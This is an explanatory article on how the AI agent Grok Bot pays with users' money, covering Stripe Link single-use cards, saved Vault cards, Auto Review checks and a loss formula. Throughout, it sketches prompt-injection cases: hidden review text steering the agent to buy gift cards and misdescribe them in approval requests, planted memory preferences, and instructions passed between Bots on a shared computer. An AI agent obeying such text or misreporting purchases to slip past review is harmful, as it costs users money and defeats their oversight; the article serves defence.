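# Safeguards and risks when Grok Bot spends users' money

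## Grok Bot and the ways it can pay

Grok Bot is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The AI arm of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, launched it in August 2026. That business was then called SpaceXAI and is now called SpaceXSI. Within three weeks of the launch, Grok Bot could shop online with its users' money. Grok products have since gained other ways to spend, some in dollars and some in crypto, and the safeguards differ considerably from one to the next.

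Most people have used AI as a chatbot, which answers a question and stops. A chatbot asked about flights to Denver can list fares, and the user then books the flight. An agent given the same task opens the airline's website, chooses a flight, types in the passenger's name and continues to the payment form. At each step, a language model reads the screen and picks the next click or keystroke, so an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong month in a calendar, can carry through to checkout.

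SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*, the introductory page of its documentation, describes "an agent with access to a real computer in the cloud" and suggests jobs such as booking dinner or keeping a calendar up to date. The computer is a virtual machine, a computer simulated on a server, with a browser, a command line and file storage. According to SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*, sign-ins and browser sessions persist between tasks, and work continues after the user closes the laptop. One user can run several Bots, each with its own job and chat, but they all share the same machine, so if one Bot signs in to a shop, the others are signed in too. A user can also set up a routine, which starts a Bot on a schedule or when an email arrives, so a Bot may reach a checkout with nobody watching.

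Grok Bot users sign in with accounts from Cursor, a coding-software company. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* sets out the principle that a Bot starts with no access and can use only the accounts that its user or team grants. The Bot hands control of the computer back to a person when a site requires a passkey (a login credential held on the user's device and unlocked by fingerprint, face or PIN) or when a bank needs to verify a card payment.

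Grok Bot and the Grok chatbot, SpaceXSI's conversational assistant, are two different apps, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions*. News reports can confuse them. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026), for instance, describes a new Grok Bot feature as a plan for "xAI's Grok chatbot". The difference matters when judging the risks because a safeguard that protects payments in one app may be absent from the other.

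### How the spending features arrived

Payment companies had spent over a year preparing for purchases by AI agents. Grigera Naón (2026), in *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto*, reports that Visa and Mastercard started programmes for such purchases in April 2025. The payments company Stripe later built an agent wallet on top of Link, its consumer wallet, which holds a user's cards and bank accounts. In Stripe's launch post, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill argues that payment protocols made for machines are "still gaining adoption", so agents have to pay in ways that shops already accept. Link can therefore give an agent a single-use card number.

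SpaceXSI (2026) dates Grok Bot's introduction to 11 August 2026. It began as a beta, and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put the starting price at $120 a month. On 26 August the company opened it to subscribers of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and Cursor Teams. Purchases through Link followed on 28 August for users in the United States. The software's release history fits that date. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026) lists "virtual cards" among the additions in a desktop version released early on 29 August UTC, when it was still the evening of 28 August in America. Stripe has since confirmed that Link's agent wallet helps power Grok Bot's payments.

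Three days after the Link purchases began, on 31 August, the crypto payments company MoonPay brought its wallet tool PayBox to the Grok chatbot.

Grok Bot's Finance integration came on 26 September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) reproduces the announcement on X, which invites users to link bank, card and investment accounts and then ask the Bot "to help manage your spending, investments, and more". The announcement leaves open whether "manage" means giving advice or moving money. A link that lets software read a balance does not, by itself, let it make a transfer. The Grok chatbot has a separate connection through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other firms' apps. The Paypers' *Grok links to Plaid to access US users financial data* describes using that connection to answer questions about spending, savings and investments.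 If Grok Bot's integration works in the same way, it adds little to the sums a Bot can spend, but it gives a detailed picture of the user's finances to a system that also reads strangers' web pages. Signing in to a bank's website on the cloud computer goes further, because the Bot can then access the bank's own transfer form.

The introduction of saved cards is harder to date. Grok Bot stores logins and payment cards in Vault. SpaceXSI's list of announcements has no entry for cards in Vault up to the middle of October, but by 12 November its *Grok Bot security FAQ* described them as an existing feature. The 23 November version of SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* gives the plainest account of what saved cards change, which is that a card fills in at checkout "without a separate approval each time".

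Godwin (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta*, still described Grok Bot as a beta on 20 September. Copes, in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, treats the beta as over but warns that access rules, prices and usage limits still change often.

### Which product pays by which route

Grok Bot can pay through Link, whose *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists it among the agents that can use the wallet. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* describes how the agent sends a spend request for a particular purchase, the customer approves it, and Link returns a credential good for one payment. If that credential is a single-use card, the number the shop receives can't be used for a second purchase. Link also advertises a looser setting, in which the user approves a budget and lets the agent handle the rest. A user who chooses this setting gives up the check on each purchase, even if each card number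 works only once.

Grok Bot can also pay with a card saved in Vault, in which case the shop gets the user's ordinary card and Stripe does not send a request to the user's phone. The user decides once, when saving the card, to trust the Bot with it, and that decision covers purchases the user has not yet thought of. By mid-November, SpaceXSI was also offering three options in between: a card that the user types into a secure form, Shop Pay on Shopify stores, and X Money.

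The two products are easiest to confuse when it comes to crypto. MoonPay's *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026) explains how to add PayBox on grok.com, the chatbot's website. A user can then ask Grok to turn $100 into a stablecoin (a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar) or book a flight. Grok prepares the transaction, and the user approves it with a passkey. PayBox works with the user's cards and with self-custodial wallets, in which the user controls the keys and no bank or exchange holds the funds.

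It is probably technically possible for Grok Bot to use PayBox too, but neither MoonPay nor SpaceXSI has documented it. MoonPay announced PayBox for the chatbot, and SpaceXSI's guide to connecting apps doesn't list it. However, according to the same guide, Grok Bot users can add a custom connector by pasting in a server address, which is how the chatbot's users add PayBox. A Bot can also add such a connector itself. This doesn't establish that the combination works, or that the passkey step would look the same on a Bot's cloud computer as it does in a chat.

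In an exchange account, unlike a self-custodial wallet, the exchange holds the customer's crypto. Coinbase, a large US exchange, opened its accounts to AI assistants in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). Daodu (2026), in *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, lists Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as assistants that can place real trades there, and judges that the safeguards leave most of the risk with the customer. In *Grok Dominates Coinbase's AI Trading with a 60% Share*, Daodu (2026) attributes about 60% of AI agent trading on Coinbase in mid-September to Grok. But "Grok" could mean the chatbot, Grok Bot or both, so the figure cannot be taken as a measure of what Grok Bot's users do. Grok Bot does have a documented connection to the brokerage Robinhood. SpaceXSI's general rule for connected apps is that the Bot can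 do only what the user's account can already do in that service, which could be a great deal in a brokerage account.

### Error, injection and fraud

Agent error is a bad payment that nobody intended. The Bot misreads the request or the page and buys two of something when the user wanted one, or a subscription when the user wanted a single issue. The shop is honest and has charged what its checkout page showed.

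In a prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, email or post, and an AI system wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, a product review might contain an instruction for AI readers to add a gift card to the basket, in text too faint for human shoppers to notice. Grok Bot encounters plenty of text from strangers. It can read public posts on X, and if the user claims an email address for it, anyone can write to that address.

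Fraud is deception for money, as when a fake shop takes payment and sends nothing. It doesn't require hidden text, because the Bot can follow its user's request faithfully and still pay a thief. Asking the user for approval does little to prevent this if the shop fools the user too.

### The cost of a bad payment

Four quantities decide how much these threats cost, and a short formula joins them:

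Expected loss per payment = e × (1 − c) × A × (1 − r)

Here e is the fraction of the agent's proposed payments that are bad, and c is the fraction of those bad payments that the user catches before the money moves. A is the amount exposed, and r is the fraction of it that the user gets back.

As an invented example, suppose one proposed payment in a hundred is bad, the user catches 60% of the bad ones, each bad payment exposes $80, and the user recovers three-quarters of any loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.4 × $80 × 0.25, or 8 cents per proposed payment. If the user stops checking payments, it rises to 20 cents. If the user keeps checking but recovers nothing, it is 32 cents. If the user doesn't check and each bad payment exposes $2,000, the expected loss is $5 per proposed payment, even with three-quarters of losses recovered.

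Each safeguard works mainly on one of the four variables. An approval request is meant to raise c. A spending limit on a single-use card keeps A down, and a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment through the cardholder's bank after a dispute) raises r. The agent's skill and its resistance to hidden instructions affect e, which Grok Bot users have unusually little control over. SpaceXSI explains that Grok Bot picks a model for each task, sometimes one from another company, and doesn't let users choose the model or see which one was used. A good test result for one model is therefore weak evidence about how Grok Bot will handle the next purchase.

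Because the formula multiplies its terms, the same improvement cuts the loss by a larger fraction when a safeguard is already good. Catching 95% of bad payments instead of 90% halves the loss, while catching 15% instead of 10% cuts it by about a twentieth.

The formula is a simplification and can understate the risk. It treats the four quantities as independent, but an attacker will try to change several at once by choosing a payment that looks ordinary to the user and is hard to reverse. The losses from error, injection and fraud should also be estimated separately and then added, because a user may easily notice a doubled order but have no way to recognize a fake shop. An average also hides rare, large losses. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50 both average 50 cents, but few people would feel the same about them. Finally, the result is a loss per payment,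 and an agent that shops all night can make many payments. If a routine repeats the same mistake every morning, the second loss is almost certain.

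## How a purchase through Stripe Link is approved and charged

Before Grok Bot can pay through Link, its user has to connect the two accounts. The user signs in to Link from the agent's app, supplies identity and payment details, sets up a passkey and authorises the connection. The agent's software then holds an access token, a string of characters that identifies it to Link as acting for that one user. Stripe separates permission to pay from permission to read the user's bank transactions, so a developer can ask for either one alone. The payment permission only lets the agent ask for money and does not approve any particular purchase.

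### From the request to the charge

At checkout, the agent first works out how the shop takes payment, which determines the type of credential it needs. It then sends Link a spend request. According to Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend*, the request must include an amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters, plus the shop's name and web address if the agent will pay by card. In the guide's sample request, an agent asks for $35 to buy a book from Stripe Press and adds that the customer started the purchase through a shopping assistant.

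Link notifies the user, who approves or denies the request in the Link app or on its website. Link accepts a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID for this step but not a password, so that only a human can approve. A Bot, which has its own computer, might find the user's Link password in a file or an email, but it can't complete a fingerprint check on the user's phone.

A request expires without a charge if the user doesn't respond. Stripe tells developers that users have 30 minutes to respond, while Link's customer FAQ says 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another. The shorter figure may come from Stripe's command-line tool, which by default stops waiting after 10 minutes. An agent with that setting could stop waiting while the user still had 20 minutes to approve, and the user might then approve a purchase that the agent never completes. Link warns customers that approval doesn't guarantee that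 the agent received the credential or that the shop created an order. A denial ends the request, though the agent may send a new one for the same item.

When the user approves, Link places an authorisation for the requested amount on the user's card or bank account. An authorisation reserves money without yet moving it, so a pending amount can appear before the agent has bought anything. Link then gives the agent one of three credentials.

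By default, Link provides a single-use card with a number, security code, expiry date and billing address, which works in an ordinary card form. The card in Stripe's sample has an expiry year of 2029 but is valid for only 12 hours after the agent created the request. Stripe advises agents that run on servers, as Grok Bot does, to save the card details in a restricted file, because a program's ordinary output can end up in the model's transcripts and in logs.

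When one piece of software pays another directly, without a checkout form, it uses a Shared Payment Token instead of a card number. According to Stripe's *Agentic commerce*, each token is valid for only one seller, one amount and a set period.

The Link Pay Token is for checkout pages that run on Stripe and have Link switched on. The agent searches the page for a block hidden from human shoppers and reads the shop's Stripe account number from it. Once the user has approved the purchase, the agent puts the token into a field in the same block. The token also supplies the billing and shipping addresses, so the agent has fewer fields to get wrong. The design is slightly awkward for security because hidden text on a web page can also carry prompt injection, so the agent has to trust Stripe's block but no other hidden text.

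Stripe's documents don't specify which of the three Grok Bot uses. The "virtual cards" in its August desktop release suggest that it uses single-use cards, and it may also use tokens. Stripe says Meta's agent Muse uses both, paying directly at the more than one million businesses that accept Link and getting a single-use card for purchases elsewhere.

Sometimes the user's bank requires its own identity check, known as 3D Secure, before allowing a payment. Once the user completes the check, the same request continues. After the agent finishes checking out, Link authorises the final cost on the user's payment method. The shop then has up to seven days to collect the money before the authorisation expires. The bank statement shows the shop's name, sometimes with "LINK*" in front of it, and the Link app keeps a record of the purchase and a log of what the agent did.

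### Who writes the approval request

The agent supplies nearly everything in a spend request. The table lists the main parts and what Stripe documents about enforcing each.

| Part of the request | Who supplies it | Documented effect when the shop charges |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | The agent | Link refuses a charge above it |
| Currency | The agent, with US dollars as the default | No refusal listed for a mismatch |
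| Shop | The agent for a single-use card, Link for a token | A Shared Payment Token works for one seller; no refusal listed for a card used elsewhere |
| Reason for the purchase | The agent | None |
| Items, quantities, pictures | The agent, if it chooses to | None |
| Subtotal, tax and shipping lines | The agent, if it chooses to | None, apart from the overall maximum |

The user is therefore reading the agent's own account of what it is about to do. If a Bot mistakes last year's headphones for this year's and puts them in the basket, its explanation and the item line will probably both name this year's. The agent also supplies the web link for the product picture. Stripe describes no step in which Link compares the request with the shop's basket. Hidden instructions that persuade a model to buy a gift card could also persuade it to describe the gift card as a phone case. An agent's developer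 can reduce the risk by having ordinary software, rather than the model, copy the item and price from the checkout page, but Stripe leaves that to the developer.

The shop's name is more trustworthy when the agent pays with a token, because Link then identifies the seller itself instead of relying on a name from the agent. This makes it harder for a misled agent to present one shop as another, although the shop itself could still be dishonest.

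The documented fields of the request don't include a delivery address. The agent can look up the addresses saved in the user's Link wallet, and Stripe tells developers to use the default one unless the customer picks another. But a request could show the right headphones at the right price while the order went to an old flat. A user can ask the Bot to include the address in its explanation. That would help catch a mistake, but it would do very little if the Bot were following someone else's instructions.

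### What Link enforces at the checkout

The limit on amount is the best documented. If a charge exceeds the approved sum, Link reports an error and the agent has to create a new request for the correct sum. The limit to one use is nearly as clear. Stripe tells developers that a virtual card can't work twice, and Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, which covers the card-issuing system underneath Link, lists automatic invalidation after use as a feature of single-use cards. Either control may sometimes fail, since Link's FAQ lists charges above the approved amount and duplicate charges among the problems that its support team handles.

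The evidence for a limit by merchant is weaker. Hill wrote in Stripe's launch post that a credential "can be scoped with controls like amount, currency, and merchant", which describes what the system allows. Stripe goes a little further for Muse, calling the single-use card "scoped to the approved purchase", but does not specify whether that scope includes the merchant. An agent must name the merchant when it requests a single-use card. However, Stripe's list of problems that can interrupt a request includes a charge that is too large but not a charge from a different merchant.

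Link could probably restrict a card to the named shop. The underlying system lets a business approve or decline each charge as it arrives, based on the shop's details, or restrict a card to certain categories of merchant. A category restriction would be less precise, because a card meant for one electronics shop would still work at any other. Link may well lock Grok Bot's cards to the named shop or to a currency, but Stripe doesn't document either restriction. Until it documents more, a Grok Bot user can reasonably rely on the maximum amount and the single use, but not on a merchant lock.

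Locking the card to one shop would help mainly against theft, because a thief who stole an unused card number could spend it only at the shop named in the request. It would not protect a user whose agent chose a fake shop, because the agent would name that shop in its request and Link would lock the card to it.

Link also limits spending across the whole wallet. An agent's software can look up the maximum per transaction, per day and per 30 days, any of which may be unlimited. Link tells customers that their limit depends on their purchase behaviour and on the agent, that it resets daily, and that they can't have it raised. Stripe's documents give no figures for Grok Bot, so a user can't work out in advance the maximum that a series of approved requests could cost.

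### A $180 pair of headphones

Suppose a user asks Grok Bot to buy a particular pair of headphones that a shop lists at $180. The Bot doesn't yet know the tax or shipping cost, so it asks Link for up to $200 and includes a line item for headphones at $180. The user approves, and Link issues a single-use card with a $200 limit. According to Link's FAQ, the user has approved only the proposed spending amount, though they may think they agreed to buy those headphones for $180.

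At checkout, the shop adds 9% sales tax ($16.20) and $15.80 for shipping, bringing the total to $212. If the Bot submits the card anyway, the payment is declined because the charge is $12 over the limit. The Bot then has to send a new request for $212.

A more careful agent would notice the total and raise the limit before paying. Under Stripe's procedure, the agent updates the approved request with the new total ($212, not the $12 difference) and asks the user to approve it again. If the user agrees, Link increases the reservation and the same card covers the higher price. The agent can do this only if it hasn't yet used the card successfully, and Stripe warns that an increase may fail. If it does, the original request remains valid for $200, or the agent can cancel it and start again.

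A price change that stays below the limit doesn't trigger another approval request. With free shipping, the total would have been $196.20, and the user would have learned of the extra $16.20 from the receipt. Because higher limits mean fewer repeat requests, developers have an incentive to have their agents ask for them. A $300 limit would have covered the $15.80 shipping charge without a second request, but it would also have covered an unwanted $80 carrying case.

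In an update, an agent can change the amount, the shop's web address, the currency, the payment method and the item lines. Stripe states that raising the amount requires fresh approval, but it doesn't say whether changing only the other details does. If those changes need no approval, the record in the user's account could contain details that the user never saw.

Now suppose the Bot mistakenly picks last year's model of the headphones, which the shop also sells for $180. The card doesn't stop this payment, because the shop, the amount and the number of charges are as expected. Under Link's terms, users are responsible for everything their agents buy, even if an agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them. Link suggests contacting the agent's developer or returning the goods to the shop. Whether the user gets the money back depends on the shop's return policy and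 the rules for card disputes.

Each card number works only once, so a second charge should fail if the shop's website hangs and the Bot presses the pay button again, or if the shop tries to take another $180 the next day. But if the Bot wrongly concludes that its first attempt failed, it can send a new spend request. If the user approves it, Link will issue a second card and the user will pay for a second pair of headphones. Stripe gives developers a partial remedy, a label called an idempotency key. If an agent repeats a request with the same key, Link returns its original response and creates nothing new. This works only if the agent realises that it is retrying the old purchase. Link advises users to check their Link activity and the shop's order history and, if there is no order, to contact support before approving another request for the same item.

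If criminals copy the shop's customer database after the purchase, the user loses no money. The card number the Bot used is now worthless, and the database never contained the user's real card number. The thieves may still learn the user's name and billing address, which the Bot entered along with the card.

Theft before use is more serious. A thief could capture the card details through a malicious program on the Bot's computer or a fake checkout page that records what the Bot types. The thief could then spend up to $200, at any shop if Link hasn't locked the card to one, but would have to do so before the Bot paid and before the card expired. A user who realises in time can disconnect the agent in the Link app, which makes all its existing requests and cards expire. The amount exposed (A in the loss formula) is still only $200, whereas with the user's ordinary credit card it would be whatever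 credit was left, perhaps $10,000.

Suppose the shop has ticked a box for a $3-a-month warranty plan and the Bot leaves it ticked. With free shipping and no tax on the plan, the first charge is $199.20, which is under the limit, so the charge goes through. A month later the shop tries to collect another $3, but the charge fails because the card number has already been used. The user avoids the renewal payments but hasn't cancelled the plan, and the shop may think the user still owes the money. If the user wanted the subscription, it would lapse unless the agent paid again with a new request. Vellum, another company whose assistant pays through Link, lists renewing a subscription among the jobs its assistant can do this way.

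This protection might not extend to purchases with a Link Pay Token. Stripe's sample request for that token is for a subscription. The token expires within 30 minutes, but once the agent enters it, the payment form changes to show a saved card with the customer's email address. Stripe's guide doesn't explain how a shop collects the second month's payment, or whether the customer has to approve it. A user can make sure that a free trial won't turn into a monthly bill by cancelling it with the seller.

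### Approving a budget instead of each purchase

When Hill introduced the wallet, users had to review every request, but Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. Link now advertises an option to approve a budget but doesn't specify which agents offer it. Other documents suggest that not all of them do. According to Link's FAQ, each purchase requires biometric approval, and Stripe's developer guide explains how to request a single purchase but not a budget. There is no documentary evidence that a Grok Bot user can approve a budget through Link, so it is safer to assume that each Link purchase needs its own approval.

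If Grok Bot offers budgets, now or in the future, Link would still create a new card number for every purchase, so a number stolen from a shop would still be useless. But nobody would review each payment before it went through. With a $600 monthly budget, the Bot could buy the wrong headphones three times at $180 each, and the user would find out afterwards from the log.

A budget can sometimes be safer than separate approvals. A $50 budget caps total spending at $50, whereas ten approvals of $200 each expose $2,000, and approvals reduce that risk only if the user reads each request carefully. For small, repetitive purchases such as printer paper, a tight budget might protect a busy person better than a stream of requests. For a one-off purchase such as headphones, a separate request gives the user a chance to notice the wrong model, if the agent has described it correctly.

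### Rules about what the agent may buy

Stripe's *Agentic payments for marketplaces* describes a design for a smart fridge that orders groceries. Household rules define what the fridge's agent may buy, and a separate approval step, perhaps in a phone app, controls when it may use the household's money. Link is an optional part that provides "bounded payment capability" without giving the fridge or the marketplace a card number, and the design doesn't rely on it to judge whether a purchase is sensible.

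A rule such as "milk and eggs, but no alcohol" has to be enforced in the first part of that design, because a card with a $40 limit can also buy $40 of wine. Even a reliable lock restricting the card to one supermarket wouldn't help if the supermarket sold both groceries and wine. Software would need to check the items in the basket, ideally using the shop's own data instead of the agent's description, so that the household could reject the wine before Link issued a card.

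A Grok Bot user who wants particular headphones needs a similar check on the model number. Link's documents don't describe one, so the user has to compare the request with the shop's page or rely on any checks SpaceXSI applies to the Bot's actions before it pays.

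## Grok Bot's action checks, saved cards and shared computer

Grok Bot's own check, Auto Review, runs before the Bot acts, however it pays. For a Link purchase, Link also sends the user a request. For a purchase with a card saved in Vault, Auto Review may be the only thing that can stop a bad payment before the shop takes the money.

### What Auto Review examines

Auto Review is a second AI model that assesses what the Bot is about to do. *Grok Bot security*, a product documentation page that uses an older company name, xAI, lists what Auto Review covers: commands on the cloud computer, calls to connected apps, use of the browser and other programs, changes to routines, and jobs the Bot passes to other agents. The model can allow an action, require the user's approval or refuse it. According to SpaceXSI's approvals page, the Bot takes most actions without asking the user.

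The review takes into account what the user has asked for, counting only the user's own messages as requests, not text from web pages or emails. Suppose a user asks for headphones, and a hidden instruction in a product review causes the Bot to add a gift card. The review model should stop the purchase because the user's messages don't mention gift cards. It has much less evidence of a problem if the hidden text only steers the Bot towards a more expensive seller of the same headphones, because the user did ask for headphones.

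A specific request also helps the review model catch honest mistakes. "Buy this year's model from the maker's own shop for no more than $200" gives it a product, a seller and a price to check, while "Get me some good headphones" gives it almost nothing. xAI advises teams on its security page that "the strongest boundary is the one in the request itself".

SpaceXSI doesn't explain how much of the screen the review model receives. With the shop's page, the model could detect that the basket contains last year's headphones, but it would probably miss the error if it received only the Bot's description of its next step. SpaceXSI's security pages also give no error rate for Auto Review, so a user can't work out how much it lowers the expected loss from a payment.

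Some side effects get no review. SpaceXSI's examples are changes to most settings and additions to the Bot's memory, which stores the user's preferences and summaries of past work. If a hidden instruction led a Bot to save a false preference for a certain shop, Auto Review wouldn't examine that step. When the user asked for batteries weeks later, the Bot might go straight to that shop. Auto Review would examine the purchase, but the purchase would look like what the user had asked for. SpaceXSI's FAQ suggests asking the Bot what it remembers, which would give the user a chance to spot the false preference.

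### Approval cards and custom rules

When Auto Review requires the user's permission, an approval card (a panel with buttons, not a payment card) appears in the chat and shows the proposed action and its details. Some approval cards include a warning, for example that the action can't be undone.

"Allow once" lets the Bot carry out only that action. "Always allow" also saves a rule so that the Bot can take similar actions without asking. "Deny" stops an action, such as a purchase, and the Bot won't try it or ask about it again until the user sends another message.

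If the user doesn't answer an approval card, nothing happens, which is the right default for a purchase. A card from the user's own chat message has no time limit, while one from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes. A new message from the user also closes any open card in that chat. In a group chat, only the person who made the request can answer the card, so a colleague can't approve someone else's purchase.

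Users can write custom rules in plain language, up to 20 that tell the Bot to "Ask first" and 20 that tell it to "Allow automatically". There is no option for "never". Suppose a user lets the Bot buy printer paper automatically but wants it to ask first about any purchase over $50. The rules then work as follows:

- A $30 order of paper goes through unless Auto Review finds another reason to stop it.
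- A $90 order of paper matches both rules, and the Bot asks, because "Ask first" wins.
- A $30 ink cartridge matches neither rule, so Auto Review makes its own decision.

SpaceXSI promises that "Ask first" rules always stop matching actions, but it can be unclear whether an action matches. Auto Review relies on a model, and a model probably also decides whether an action fits a rule. A rule about "buying things" clearly covers clicking "Place order" but may not cover clicking "Start free trial". SpaceXSI recommends a short, narrow rule for each action, so a cautious user might write one rule for orders and another for trials and subscriptions.

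"Always allow" needs more care than the other buttons because it saves a rule that covers similar actions. A user who taps it when approving one order of printer paper may not realise how broadly the rule defines a similar action. The user can read and narrow the rule in the settings. If there are already 20 "Allow automatically" rules, the new one replaces the oldest. An approval card triggered by an "Ask first" rule has no "Always allow" button, so the user can't create a conflicting rule by tapping in a hurry.

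Auto Review is on by default. If a user switches it off, the Bot acts without checking first, and the custom rules stop working, including any rule to ask before a purchase. SpaceXSI keeps the rules and restores them when the user switches Auto Review back on. The company describes built-in safety checks that apply regardless of the custom rules, but doesn't make clear whether those checks still run when Auto Review is off.

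Companies on the Enterprise plan can prevent their staff from switching off Auto Review. According to Cursor, this also keeps Auto Review on for Bots that colleagues share in chats where nobody can answer an approval card. Shared Bots otherwise run without it in those chats.

### Paying with a card saved in Vault

Vault changes the usual procedure because a saved card needs no separate approval for each payment, according to SpaceXSI's approvals page of 23 November. An older, undated version of the page listed "payment confirmations" among the steps for which the Bot should hand control of the computer to the user. The current list still includes verification by the user's bank, but not payment confirmations in general. SpaceXSI thus appears to have moved the last step of an ordinary purchase from the user to the Bot in the product's first few months.

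Work on the storage underlying saved cards had begun by 1 September, days after Link purchases began. Tech Dev Notes lists functions for saving and deleting entries in a "user form vault" in a test version from that date. The listing doesn't mention payment cards, so it doesn't show when users could first save one.

SpaceXSI's documents are inconsistent about whether the Bot can see a saved card's number. The SpaceXSI security FAQ of 12 November and Cursor's guide for teams say that the model doesn't see it. However, the approvals and security pages updated on 23 November both say that in chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see the number and security code so that it can type them at checkout. SpaceXSI may have changed the feature or corrected an error, but the newer account is safer to rely on. All these pages say that the model doesn't see saved passwords.

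A model that can read the card number could type it into a fake checkout page or follow a hidden instruction to include it in a message. Auto Review should examine either action, and approval cards can warn that an action shares data outside the chat. But the protection then depends on one model detecting another's mistake. Withholding the card number from the first model would prevent both kinds of disclosure.

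SpaceXSI lets users keep approving every payment by not saving their card. When the Bot needs to pay, it can show a Secure Form, which passes what the user types to the shop's page without showing it to the model. The user can avoid saving the card by leaving the box "Securely save to Bot's vault" unchecked. A user who has already saved a card can remove it under Settings → Vault. The Bot then has to ask for the card details each time, and the user can check the basket before typing them. The shop still receives the ordinary card number, so this method lacks Link's limit on the amount.

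An "Ask first" rule for purchases should also stop a payment with a saved card, and SpaceXSI's FAQ recommends such rules. But they work only while Auto Review is on and recognises the purchase. Keeping the card out of Vault is more dependable. Some users may want to do both, because many shops store cards in customers' accounts, and removing a card from Vault doesn't remove it from the shop. If the Bot is signed in to such an account, it may be able to pay without using Vault or a Secure Form.

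### A saved card compared with a single-use card

The table compares a card saved in Vault with one of Link's single-use cards.

| | Card saved in Vault | Link single-use card |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the number? | The shop sees the ordinary card number, and so does the Bot in app chats | The Bot and the shop see only a temporary number |
| What caps the charge? | The card's credit limit or the money in the account | The amount the user approved |
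| Does the user approve each payment? | Not separately, though Auto Review may ask | Yes, unless the user has approved a budget |
| What does a leak expose? | The available credit or balance, until the bank blocks the card | The approved amount before the card is used or expires, and nothing afterwards |

The table leaves out the currency and merchant limits that Hill mentions, because Stripe doesn't document them for Grok Bot's cards.

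A leak can expose much more money with a saved card than with a single-use card. Suppose, hypothetically, that in one of every 10,000 purchases a thief captures the card number before the shop charges it and spends as much as possible. The average loss per purchase would be 2 cents with a $200 single-use card and $1, or 50 times as much, with a saved card that has $10,000 of available credit. These figures don't include bank refunds, which may cover much of the loss.

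The strongest argument for saved cards is that they let the Bot finish a job while the user is busy or asleep. If a routine reorders printer ink at 3 a.m., the user may not be awake to approve a Link request within half an hour. People who receive too many requests may also stop reading them. Users outside the United States and Canada can't get Link's single-use cards, because Stripe offers agent payments only in those two countries.

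SpaceXSI's approvals page advises users to keep purchasing "behind approval", along with deletion and publishing. A saved card makes it easy to let Grok Bot buy things without approval. This convenience is most useful for small repeat orders, where a mistake costs little, but Grok Bot could also use the same card to buy a $2,000 laptop. SpaceXSI's guidance on Vault doesn't mention a spending limit for saved cards. A user who wants unattended purchases could save a card with a low limit, which would reduce the amount at risk without requiring anyone to approve each purchase.

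### Musk's suggestion to photograph a card

On 10 October 2026, Elon Musk suggested an even quicker way to pay, in which users only had to photograph their credit card and send the picture in the chat. Grok Bot would then search the web for the best price and place the order. 快科技's *马斯克称给信用卡拍照就能用Grok购物！OpenAI高管：我干脆把卡发网上得了* (2026), a Chinese news report dated 11 October local time, gives the post in translation. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, replied with a joke about leaving a card right there and attached a picture of a made-up card bearing his name.

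The joke exaggerates, since a private chat isn't a public post, but Musk's suggestion does conflict with the documentation. The approvals page has a section headed "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat" and directs users to Vault or a Secure Form for payment details. The page doesn't explicitly ban card photos, because the detailed warning under that heading mentions passwords, one-time codes and API keys (secret codes that give software access to a service) but not card numbers. SpaceXSI's guide to the cloud computer doesn't include a photo among the ways to pay at checkout, which it lists as a saved card, a card typed into a Secure Form and a connected wallet.

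Sending a photo of a card is worse than using a Secure Form, because the model has to read the card number from the picture. The difference between a photo and Vault is smaller, since the Bot can already see a saved card's number in app chats. The main difference is that a photo becomes part of the conversation, which SpaceXSI stores outside the cloud computer. Deleting files from the computer therefore doesn't delete the photo, whereas a user can remove a card from Vault in the settings. The photo may also show other details, such as the user's name.

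Searching the web for the best price adds a separate risk. A fake shop can offer any price because it never has to deliver the goods, so an agent that looks for the lowest price and has an ordinary card number available could easily end up buying from one. A user can reduce this risk by naming the shops that the Bot may use. In the same exchange, someone said that Amazon had begun to block Grok. Musk replied that Grok would find another way to buy things and had just ordered Lego from Lego's own website. Buying directly from a well-known manufacturer is a fairly safe alternative to Amazon, but buying from an unfamiliar discount shop may not be.

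### One computer for all of a user's Bots

If a user has one Bot for shopping and another that reads posts on X, both work on the same cloud computer, with the same files and signed-in browser sessions. According to SpaceXSI's FAQ, this lets Bots hand work to one another. For example, a research Bot can save a shortlist of washing machines, and a shopping Bot can open the file and order one from a shop where the user has already signed in, without the user having to move the file or sign in again.

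The arrangement saves work but removes a barrier that users might expect. SpaceXSI warns, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Each Bot has its own screen, but only so that several can work at once. A research Bot misled by hidden text in a post on X can reach the same shop accounts as the shopping Bot. It could also save a false instruction in a file that the shopping Bot later reads. Auto Review should not treat that file as a request from the user, but the shopping Bot might still act on the instruction if the review model missed the problem.

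*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes a case in which financial details spread after agents shared one computer.

Connected wallets, like other connected apps, are available to every Bot that the user runs. Someone who connects Link for a shopping Bot has therefore also connected it for the Bot that reads X. The access token for Link stays on Cursor's servers, not on the cloud computer, so a malicious program that copied the computer's files wouldn't obtain it. But a misled Bot can use the connected app to create a spend request without having the token, and the user then has to notice that the request is wrong. Disconnecting Link removes it from all the user's Bots.

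No such request protects a saved card. SpaceXSI places Vault in the user's settings and doesn't describe a way to limit a card to one Bot, so it is safer to assume that any of the user's personal Bots can use the card. Team Bots, which colleagues share, can't use Vault.

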